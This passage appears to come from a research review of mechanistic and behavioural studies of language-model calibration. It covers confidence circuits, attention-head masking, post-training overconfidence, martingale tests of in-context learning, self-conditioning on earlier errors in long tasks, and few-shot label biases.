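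*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons changed whether the model answered from the prompt or from its stored knowledge, and had a larger effect than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons. Rescaling all the logits equally can't change which token ranks first. If the answers were the top-ranked tokens, the neurons must also affect some logits directly, and therefore affect which answer the model gives as well as its confidence.

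### Masking attention heads

Attention heads in earlier layers might also inflate token probabilities. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, looked for such heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using a method they call CoCHI. The models answered four-option questions with no worked examples in the prompt, and the researchers used the probability of the favoured letter as the measure of confidence. CoCHI sorts the answers into four classes by whether they are right or wrong and whether confidence is above or below 50%.

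For each class, the method multiplies every head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. With the model's weights frozen, it trains the gates to reproduce the answers the model already gave. It uses two opposite penalties, one that pushes the gates shut and one that pushes them open. A head whose gate stays open under both penalties counts as facilitating that class.

CoCHI then combines the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers with those that do not facilitate confident right ones. It selects the few highest-scoring heads and switches them off for every question. The main text recommends switching off six to eight heads, but the appendix gives ten for Llama and eight for each of the other models.

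The table compares the ECE after masking with the ECE after temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number. MMLU tests general knowledge and MedMCQA uses medical exam questions.

| Model | MMLU, temperature | MMLU, masking | MedMCQA, temperature | MedMCQA, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
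| Mistral-7B | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

Masking did better than a single fitted number each time and left accuracy about the same. On MMLU, though, its advantage was less than one percentage point, and fitting a number doesn't require locating anything inside the network. Ren and colleagues don't list results for the unmodified models alongside these, so the total gain is hard to judge.

The study included a random control for Llama on MMLU. Masking random heads reduced accuracy to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and gave an ECE of 0.43. This would be good evidence that the choice of heads matters if the random mask also covered ten heads, but it probably covered more. The study calls it "size-matched" without saying which mask it matched, and the same comparison includes a much broader mask. Losing only ten of Llama's 1,024 heads would be unlikely to reduce the model to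 guessing.

Another result in that comparison counts against the causal explanation. When Ren and colleagues masked only the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers, accuracy fell to 20% and ECE rose to 0.47. Because the gates had learned to reproduce the model's answers, these may be heads that the model needs to answer any question.

The number of masked heads was chosen by trying every value from 1 to 20 and keeping the one with the lowest ECE among those that lowered accuracy by no more than one point. Some arbitrary masks would probably pass that selection too. A fair control would run the same search over twenty values on random sets of heads.

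Masking raised confidence in right answers where it had been below 50% and lowered it, by a smaller amount, in the confident wrong answers that the method targets. But if the answers were grouped by the unmasked model's confidence, almost any disturbance could do this, because answers picked for unusually low or high confidence tend to move back toward the average when something reshuffles the probabilities.

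The experiment shows miscalibration in prompts with no examples and no earlier output from the model, as this view predicts, but it gives little evidence that the masked heads cause that miscalibration.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model could compute its stated confidence when a prompt asks for it, or earlier, as it finishes the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, compared these two possibilities, mostly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions, and finally a colon, after which the model gave its confidence.

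They first replaced the answer tokens with average values, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring them at the line break right after the answer brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring them at the final colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. Restoring them at the token after the line break had no effect.

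Kumaran and colleagues found clearer evidence by swapping activations between questions. They took the activation at the line break from a question where the model reported low confidence and inserted it into one where it reported high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not cause this drop, so the activation seems to carry confidence and not just the content of the answer.

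To trace the path of the confidence signal, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions. In a short version of the prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the reports, no more than a control block did. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to store a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieve it later. With the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, possibly because the signal travelled through other tokens. Most of the pattern also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

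The stored signal contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

Gemma's stated confidence tracks answer quality, but whatever it adds to the token probabilities did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a 71% chance of getting a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and a 75% chance of having a higher average token log-probability.

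### A circuit for overstatement

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied models whose stated confidence is much worse. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers' internal measure was the average logit of high ratings (70 to 99) minus that of low ratings (0 to 30).

For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt with the right answer in its place. They kept only the cases where this substitution sharply lowered the measure, meaning that the model had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one. They then used a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference.

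The 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced most of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high ratings. In Qwen, the main components were MLP layers in the last third of the network. In Llama, they were two attention heads near the middle and several MLP layers from the middle onward. About 80% of the top ten components were the same across datasets.

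Zhao and colleagues then steered the top ten components away from overconfidence by subtracting a fixed vector from each one's output. Besides ECE, they report the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. These are the results at the steering strength with the lowest ECE:

| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
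|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

These are large changes, but a forecaster with no information about individual questions can get similar scores. If a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time and always states $a$ as its confidence, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is $a(1-a)$. Qwen was right on 62.5% of the MMLU questions, so always stating 62.5% would score 0.234, better than the 0.263 it reached with steering. On NQOpen, where it was right about a fifth of the time, a constant forecast would score about 0.16, the same as it reached with steering. In these two cases, steering lowered overall confidence without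 making it useful for telling which answers were right.

The study also doesn't report steering ten randomly chosen components, so lowering confidence through other parts of the network might have worked as well. Calibration can also be improved outside the network, since fitting an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to accuracy reduced Qwen's ECE on NQOpen to 0.016.

### Does stated confidence track the quality of the answer?

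Zhao and colleagues conclude that their circuit is mostly insensitive to whether an answer is right. They base this on substitutions in Qwen. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model had answered "architect", but the right answer was "politician". Over many such cases, substituting the right answer lowered the measure by an average of 8.5, compared with 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase, such as "board game".

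The model was more confident in its own answer than in any replacement. This would fit the argument that a model treats its own text as an expert's, but the model usually also assigned a high probability to the answer it chose, so the substitutions don't separate the effect of authorship from that of probability.

They also cover a selected group of errors, because Zhao and colleagues had set aside the cases where the right answer made the model more confident. When they ran the same search on those cases, none of the top ten components matched. Qwen may therefore have other components that respond to correctness, and the main circuit describes what happens when those components have little influence.

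This makes the disagreement with Kumaran and colleagues smaller than it appears. In both studies, stated confidence depends on the answer but doesn't come from the computation that produced it. The studies differ on whether confidence tracks the answer's quality, but the models they tested also differed in calibration. Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.12 on trivia, while the 3-billion-parameter models had ECEs of about 0.5 on comparable questions. Zhao and colleagues also intervened only at the final position, where the model produces its rating, so they could have missed a signal stored right after the answer.

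A model might combine a useful signal about answer quality with a general tendency to report high numbers. If it should report 40 for one answer and 70 for another but adds 25 to both, it still ranks them correctly, and subtracting 25 fixes the ratings. Researchers could test this by steering Gemma's activations at the final position and checking whether the signal at the line break still separates right answers from wrong ones.

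### Post-training as a source of overconfidence

Post-training is a more likely source of uniform overconfidence in token probabilities than pretraining, which should remove it as it does other simple errors. This fits the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in many tuned models.

A small calculation shows how reinforcement learning could cause this. Suppose that on a group of questions a model can't tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 70%. If training gives one point for a right answer, a model that writes A with probability $p$ and B otherwise scores $0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$ on average. The average score is highest when $p$ is 100%, even though A is right only 70% of the time.

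Many training set-ups add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a standard penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{\Delta r}{\lambda}$$

where $p$ is now the starting probability and $\Delta r$ is the difference in average reward between the two answers, here 0.4. With $\lambda=0.2$, A's probability rises from 70% to about 95%. An answer that starts at 90%, and is right that often, rises to 99.8%, while an even split stays even. The new probability depends only on the old one, so a single correction curve could undo the damage in every context.

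For stated confidence, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made overconfidence worse. Zhao and colleagues ran their own experiments only on tuned models, so the results don't show whether post-training created the circuit or strengthened an existing one.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, checked whether entropy neurons could explain the change in token probabilities. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each version, they started with the last-layer neurons that had the largest output weights and picked the ten with the least direct influence on the logits. The base and tuned versions shared most of these neurons, with very similar weights, so Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the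 difference in confidence.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the study compared the neurons' output weights and not their activity. Post-training could change earlier layers so that the same neurons fire less often, which would raise confidence without altering their output weights. Du and colleagues also did not measure calibration.

Another of their results fits this view better. They found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and post-training barely changed it. For statements about which country a city is in, a classifier built from the base model's direction was 96% accurate on the tuned Llama, compared with 95% for one built from the tuned model's own direction. Post-training can evidently leave information about truth in place, at least for short factual statements, so confidence could change because later components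 use that information differently. Copying the entropy neurons' activations from the base model into the tuned one, on the same text, would show whether these neurons are among those components.

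## Tests of whether a model's own output shifts its predictions

Suppose a model reads the results of 50 coin tosses, gives heads a 60% chance on the next toss, and then makes up 50 more. The model's probability may rise or fall in any single run, depending on which results it writes, but the invented tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the average over many runs should stay at 60%. If the average moves, the model's own output has shifted its predictions.

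In other experiments, researchers insert mistakes into a model's earlier answers and count how many new mistakes it then makes. Both kinds of test can detect a predictable failure, but neither directly shows which mechanism caused it.

### The martingale property

Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the items a model has read, such as coin tosses, and let $Z_{n+1}, Z_{n+2},\dots$ be the items it goes on to write. The model has the martingale property if, for every $k\ge 1$ and every possible value $z$,

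$$p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})$$

The left side averages over everything the model might write between the two positions, so the hundredth toss should have the same chance of heads as the fifty-first if neither has been seen.

For example, suppose a model bases its prediction on ten earlier tosses, three of them heads, and gives heads a probability of 30%. If it writes "heads", the count becomes four out of eleven and the probability rises to 36.4%. If it writes "tails", the probability falls to 27.3%. The weighted average is 0.3 × 36.4% + 0.7 × 27.3% = 30%, so this model passes the test.

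The property only applies to lists whose order carries no meaning. In a story, the tenth word should have a different distribution from the first, so a shift between them isn't an error. Any Bayesian learner that knows a list's order doesn't matter must have the property. A model that lacks it on such a list is therefore not an exact Bayesian learner, but other kinds of model could also have it.

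### Coins, bell curves and patients

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether a model's own output shifts its predictions. They told models that a list contained independent draws from one source, supplied some real draws, and had the models continue the list up to 200 times. They compared the average of the first half of each continuation with the average of the second half. They also checked whether a generated value was related as strongly to a value several places later as to the next one. A model passed if its scores fell within the range that a standard Bayesian model produced under the same procedure.

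The tasks used flips of coins that land on 1 with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%; numbers drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1; and short patient records that list whether someone has a fever and whether they have a made-up disease. In the records, the disease occurs in 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one.

| Task | Items read | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
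| Coin | 50 | 25 | Most models pass; GPT-4 fails on the 30% and 50% coins |
| Coin | 50 | 100 | Failures become more frequent |
| Coin | 100 | 1,000 | Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B drift toward 1 |
| Bell curve, mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly fails |
| Patient records | 80 or 100 | 40 or 50 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fail |

Mistral 7B and the 170-billion-parameter GPT-3 did best on coins. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the study, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that the tuning may be responsible, since GPT-3.5 otherwise resembles the large GPT-3, but they didn't test this.

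A model can pass the test and still be too confident about where the next number will fall, as GPT-3.5 was on the bell curve. Its average prediction didn't drift, but the numbers it generated had a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 and is unsure of the mean should produce a variance slightly above 1.

Another test measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about a fair coin shrinks as it reads more tosses. GPT-3.5 was too certain after a few tosses and not certain enough after many, so an observer could predict the direction of its error from the number of tosses. An imperfect learning algorithm would produce this kind of dependence on the number of examples, although the study did not examine any model's internals.

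Failures on long continuations are harder to interpret. Falck and colleagues point out that a model might occasionally depart from its usual procedure, and these slips accumulate. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, 22% of 25-item continuations and 63% of 100-item continuations would contain at least one. They removed outlying runs for this reason. A failure over 1,000 items is still weak evidence about how the model handles the next five.

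### Why a failure doesn't identify the mechanism

Several of the mechanisms described so far would break the martingale property, and simple versions of them predict which way the average should move.

A copying rule that adds a fixed weight for each occurrence passes because it behaves exactly like the ten-toss model above, but a rule that adds to a token's logit fails. Suppose a model gives 1 a probability of 30%, and each 1 it writes raises the log-odds of another 1 by one while each 0 lowers them by one. After one toss, the probability of 1 is either 54% or 14%, and the average, weighted by the chance of each toss, is 25.7%. The average moves toward whichever outcome was already more likely. With a fair coin, it stays at 50% by symmetry, so comparing averages can't reveal the problem.

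Overconfident output has a similar effect. Suppose a model counts tosses correctly, but a later component multiplies all its log-odds by 1.5. When the correct probability of a 1 is 30%, the model outputs 21.9%. It then samples too few 1s and counts those samples as further tosses, so its average next prediction falls to 21.2%, and the gap keeps growing.

The bell curve is more informative for an implicit optimiser. If a model estimates the mean as a fixed step size times the sum of the numbers so far, the numbers it generates push the estimate further from zero. With the best step size for 100 examples, an estimate of −1 would reach about −1.64 after 50 generated numbers. If the model instead uses three quarters of the average as its estimate, −1 would shrink to about −0.90. Neither version drifts if the estimate starts at exactly zero.

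Models in the study did often pass the test on short continuations when the true mean was 0. This fits a drift proportional to the mean, but it would also fit a general preference for familiar numbers near zero. The drift toward 1 in the longest coin runs is also ambiguous. Logit copying would raise the predicted probability of 1 for a 70% coin and lower it for a 30% coin, so an upward drift for every coin would suggest a preference for the token "1" itself.

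These results therefore count against the strict claim that in-context learning is exact Bayesian inference, but not against the weaker claim that models treat their own text as evidence. This is because a model that treats its own answer as if an expert had written it can pass the test and still be overconfident.

The method also doesn't test whether a model discounts text marked as its own, which matters for the evidence account. For a fair test, a model must not be able to tell the real draws from its own. GPT-4's interface marked who had written what, so Falck and colleagues generated one item at a time and moved each into the user's part of the prompt, which removed the cue a model would need to discount its own text. Running the same test twice with identical tosses, once in the user's turn and once in the assistant's, would show whether that cue matters.

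### Answering the same question repeatedly

The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, and people rarely ask a chatbot to toss coins. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions, mainly with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They asked the model to write a long list of answers to one question, a single letter per line, in proportion to the probability it assigned to each option. They also told it to draw each answer independently and ignore the ones above. Each question had only four or five possible letters, so they could read the model's exact probability for each from its output instead of estimating it from samples.

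The average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off, so the property fails early on. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulated answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty. Five answers of C indicate a confident model, while a mixture of A and C indicates an undecided one, and the model can base later predictions on that record.

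Two methods also reduced the early drift. The simpler one adds seed answers to the prompt. These are answers the same model gives when asked the question normally, several separate times. Adding five seed answers removed most of the drift.

As an alternative, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that its early predictions in a list matched its later ones, using those later predictions rather than the correct answers as training targets. This reduced drift further, including on benchmarks whose questions were not used in training.

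Stability did not guarantee better answers. These are Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, asked once | 78% | 0.107 |
| Long list, no seed answers | 50% | 0.127 |
| Long list, one seed answer | 74% | 0.152 |
| Long list, five seed answers | 78% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seed answers | 77% | 0.067 |

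Without seeds, the model's predictions eventually stabilised, but they favoured the right answer far less often than when the model was asked an ordinary question. The unusual prompt probably caused some of that loss and some of the early drift. Adding seeds restored accuracy and stabilised the predictions, but it increased expected calibration error (ECE) on this benchmark. Fine-tuning then reduced ECE.

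The pattern differed again on OLMo. With questions from a small version of MMLU, ECE was 0.094 for the plain list and 0.140 after fine-tuning with one seed answer, although fine-tuning reduced drift in every comparison. Each benchmark supplied at most 200 questions, so small differences in ECE could be noise. Kim and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't ensure calibration and that a stabilised prediction may still be false.

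Lock-in can also leave the average stable, as in the expert-author example, because runs that settle on different answers cancel out. A test for this has to group the runs by what the model wrote first and compare confidence with accuracy in each group.

The seed-answer result does not favour one explanation over the others. The model could use the five letters in the prompt to infer who is answering, an attention head could copy them, or an internal learner could learn from them as examples.

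Kim and colleagues also studied written solutions to maths and science problems with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They compared the model's average internal representations of successive solutions. These again changed most at the start and then became more alike. The pattern therefore also appears in longer text, but similar representations are only a rough sign of similar beliefs.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

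Most long tasks don't have a short list of possible answers whose probabilities can be read. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy instead, on a task so simple that any failure is surprising. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 five-letter words an integer between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and write only the new total.

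If a model had a 99% chance of getting each turn right, independent of the other turns, it would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half its runs had no mistakes by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a small constant error rate can't explain the result.

Accuracy could fall because the context grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the model added the correct amount to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the score reflects only new mistakes.

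Even when the history contained no errors, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Three systems with over 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but all three got worse when the history contained mistakes.

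The evidence account easily explains this. Wrong totals suggest an author who is bad at sums, and a model predicting such an author's text will write more of them. This error is the opposite of the one in the expert-author case, because here the model treats its text as the work of someone unreliable.

An implicit learner would also be affected. If it fits a hundred turns of words and totals, and half the totals are wrong, it will learn a worse rule for addition. Copying is a less natural explanation, because the right total is usually a number that hasn't followed that word before, though an attention head could still copy digits from a wrong line. Components that only rescale confidence can't explain the effect, since they don't change the top answer.

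Making every planted total exactly one too high could distinguish the first two explanations. A model that learns from the planted totals should start giving totals that are one too high, while a model that has only inferred a careless author should make varied mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues link their finding to *How language model hallucinations can snowball* (2023), which describes how one false claim leads a model to make others. The two effects may have different causes. Claims that snowball usually support the original falsehood, as one would expect from an author who stands by what they wrote. Later slips in addition don't support an earlier wrong total, so they look more like the work of a careless author.

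The experiment doesn't show whether the model was calibrated, because Sinha and colleagues recorded whether its totals were right but not the probabilities it assigned to them. If the model's confidence fell in step with its accuracy, its failures would predictably increase, but its probabilities would still match how often it was right. Recording the probability of each total at turn 100, for each planted error rate, would settle this.

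### What reduces self-conditioning

By contrast, when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer (thinking mode), their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Two things could explain this. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, which may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text in the same style. The software also deletes earlier reasoning from the context, so the model works on each turn more independently. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues read, the models didn't refer back to their earlier totals.

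Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not by itself stop them from getting worse as the error rate in their context rose. The earlier reasoning stayed in the context, and the researchers had generated it with a program, errors included. Prompting models to recheck the whole sum at each turn helped Gemma early on but filled the context sooner, and the Qwen reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

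Gemma 3 12B was also more accurate when its context included only the most recent turns, and a shorter window worked better. This is consistent with self-conditioning, but a short window also reduces the effect of context length, so the result doesn't isolate the cause. Removing old turns works in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs, which is not true of most tasks.

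A model also generates its own chain of reasoning, yet its accuracy doesn't have to collapse as the chain grows. When allowed to reason freely within one turn, GPT-5, released in 2025, added up 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy. If mistakes were independent and never corrected, that would mean at most about one mistake per 10,000 steps. The simple form of the evidence account gives no reason to expect this, but training that rewards right answers does.

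Self-conditioning may also occur outside artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read another team's annotated failures of AI agents and judged that some resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating an earlier mistake until the task failed. These made up about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks, 33% on online shopping tasks and 48% on simulated household tasks. The judgement was subjective, and an agent that repeats an action might be copying rather than reasoning from a false premise.

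### A wrong count carried forward

A model can fail on a long task because it handles the current input badly or because it has lost track of information from earlier in the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored these failures separately. Qwen3-8B processed 400 ledger records with thinking mode off. For each record, it wrote a running count of the records, a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied word. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's own answers, right or wrong, stayed in the context.

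In 8,000 steps over 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong. Errors in the code and the sum, which Serval calls local processing, stayed at about 0.4% per step. But the model got worse at recognizing duplicates. Counting each run only up to its first such error, the error rate rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after step 200. Some late errors were duplicates the model missed after a gap of 150 or 300 steps. Others were new codes it reported as old, which happened once in the first halves of the runs and 39 times in the second halves.

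Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain all of this increase. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate of duplicate errors still rose after step 200, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Those are few errors, but a second computer gave almost the same figures.

Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier lines. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and did not correct it within 20 steps. When a message before each record stated the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

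This resembles self-conditioning, but Sinha and colleagues would have scored all of those later lines as right, because each was one more than the line before. The planted mistake stayed in the total but led to no new mistakes. The two studies therefore show different ways for an error to persist, and the error rate rose only in the running-sum task.

Putting a block of irrelevant text before each record also made the count fail in all 20 runs of 400 steps. The text had no clear effect on errors in local processing, though the data don't rule out an increase of as much as 60%. In a later experiment with runs of 200 steps, the irrelevant text caused count errors in 15 of 20 runs. No runs had count errors when the true count was added before each record, but 19 did when filler of the same length was added instead.

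A single reminder, given just after the first error, was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered and then failed again, and five never recovered. One recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge.

Serval describes this behaviour without claiming to identify its mechanism. The model might treat its previous line as reliable, as in the evidence account. It might also have learned a rule from the list, such as "add one to the last number", or be continuing a familiar pattern. An induction head alone can't produce the next count, because that number hasn't yet appeared. The model also had instructions to keep a count, so continuing from its last line was a sensible policy.

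The result with the repeated reminder is evidence against a strong version of lock-in, in which a model keeps relying on its own number whatever it is told. But the study is narrow. It has one author, tested mostly one small model, and used French prompts and the simplest possible counting task.

### Systematic errors that look random

If the same task goes wrong in a different way each time, the errors seem random, and nobody could forecast them from the prompt. Statisticians measure this by splitting the average squared error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

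$$\mathbb{E}[e^2]=(\mathbb{E}[e])^2+\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

Here $e$ is the error at some step, and the averages are over repeated runs. Suppose that at step 150 half the runs have the right count, a quarter are one too low and a quarter are one too high. The average error is 0 and the average squared error is 0.5, so by the formula all of the squared error is variance.

But an observer who reads line 149 of a run can predict the error in line 150 almost perfectly. The variance has to be split again, according to what the model has already written, $h$:

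$$\mathrm{Var}(e)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[e\mid h]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(e\mid h)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the part that a reader of the context could predict, and the second is the part that they could not. In the example, the terms are 0.5 and 0. These errors would look random in a study that measured only bias and variance across runs, although they are predictable while the model is writing.

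In Serval's ledger, with one reminder available, the first wrong count came anywhere from step 17 to step 198, and five runs had no wrong counts. Nobody could have predicted the step from the prompt alone, but after the first wrong count, the next wrong line was easy to predict.

Results from the running-sum task suggest how large the last term is, the part that remains random once the history is fixed. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B produce several totals from the same history at each turn and kept the most common one. If most mistakes had been random, with the right total still the most likely, this vote should have removed them, but it helped only slightly. Always choosing the most likely token didn't change the overall pattern either. On this task, then, the model's most likely answer given its context was often wrong, and most of its errors were not due to random sampling alone.

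## Tests of whether few-shot errors come from copying, updating or prior expectations

In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the experimenter writes every example, so the model has no earlier output of its own to react to. Researchers can then change one thing at a time by making the labels wrong, reordering the examples, adding more of them, or disabling particular attention heads. The expected results differ depending on whether the errors come from copying, updating or prior expectations.

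### Biases toward certain labels

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described three biases that cause few-shot errors and depend on the labels alone. With majority-label bias, a model favours the label that appears most often in the examples. With recency bias, it favours labels near the end of the prompt. With common-token bias, it favours answers that are frequent in its training text, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia".

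Favouring the majority label can be reasonable. Suppose six of eight headlines in a prompt are labelled "Positive". Someone who knew nothing else about the source could add one imaginary headline of each kind to the count and reasonably estimate a 7/10 chance that the next headline is positive. A model that leans toward "Positive" by that much is learning from its context. The lean becomes a predictable error if it is stronger than that, or if the experimenter chose an unrepresentative set of examples.

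Recency bias is easier to call an error, because if the examples are in random order, the last label is no more informative than the first. Common-token bias doesn't require any examples, so it is closer to a prior expectation. The token-frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues described could contribute to it.

None of these biases shows which mechanism caused it. An attention head that copies labels could favour the majority label, and so could a learner that counts labels to estimate how common each one is. Either could also give too much weight to the end of the prompt.

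The 2021 results date from the GPT-3 era, but models from 2024 also tended to follow the last task in Opiełka and colleagues' mixed prompt.

### Calibration as examples accumulate

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, measured how calibration changes as a prompt gains examples. They concluded that models tend to become worse calibrated at first and then better. These are some of the ECE values they reported for LLaMA-30B, with accuracy in brackets:

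| Examples | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AGNews) | Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 (61%) | 0.261 (37%) | 0.048 (36%) |
| 1 | 0.163 (93%) | 0.043 (83%) | 0.232 (59%) |
| 2 | 0.139 (94%) | 0.049 (82%) | 0.290 (61%) |
| 4 | 0.112 (96%) | 0.049 (82%) | 0.283 (64%) |
| 8 | 0.080 (96%) | 0.047 (86%) | 0.289 (65%) |

Only the film reviews clearly show the rise and fall. On news topics, one example removed most of the error. On CommonsenseQA, where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the error rose and stayed high.

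ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but the accuracy figures limit how much of it can be overconfidence. With one film review in the prompt, the model was right 93% of the time and its ECE was 0.163. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of that error, so underconfidence must account for at least 0.093. The one example raised accuracy by 32 percentage points, but the model's confidence didn't rise enough to match.

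A learner that underreacts to its first few examples would behave like this, whether its steps are too small or its prior is too strong. The model may also have still given some probability to words that weren't labels. On the reasoning tasks, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that many of the model's wrong answers had high confidence. Predicting the direction of the error would therefore require knowing the task as well as the number of examples.

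Two further experiments in the same study help distinguish the explanations. One tested whether temperature scaling could correct the probabilities, as it should if a single component makes all of them too extreme or too cautious. With one film review in the prompt, LLaMA-2-7B had an ECE of 0.223, and fitting a separate temperature for each prompt lowered it only to 0.176. A more flexible correction lowered the ECE to below 0.01 but, as in the headline example, such a correction could still leave a bias toward the last label.

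The other experiment repeated one example instead of adding new ones. With eight different film reviews, LLaMA-7B was 95% accurate and had an ECE of 0.064. With the worse of two ways of repeating a single review, accuracy fell from 74% with one copy to 61% with eight, and ECE rose from 0.098 to 0.219. An ideal learner would ignore the extra copies because they contain no new information. A copying head would add support for the repeated label with each copy, but so would a learner that treated each copy as new evidence. The result therefore counts against ideal updating but does not show that copying is the cause.

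*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of model, Flan-T5-large, and found that examples clearly lowered ECE on only two of seven datasets. I would not put much weight on the size of its figures. On film reviews, it reports an ECE of 0.915 at 95% accuracy, which would mean that the model gave almost no probability to answers that were nearly always right. But it also reports a log loss of 0.135, which implies a typical probability of about 87% for the correct answer.

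Nakkiran and colleagues' more reassuring results for newer base models don't show what happens with one or two examples, because every prompt had five.

### Wrong labels, layer by layer

If a model copies labels from its examples, wrong labels should lead to wrong answers. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested this on 14 classification datasets with up to 40 examples per prompt. They swapped the labels consistently, so every sports story in a prompt might be labeled "Business". With 40 examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correct labels. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the examples used, which suggests it was imitating the swap and not just becoming less accurate.

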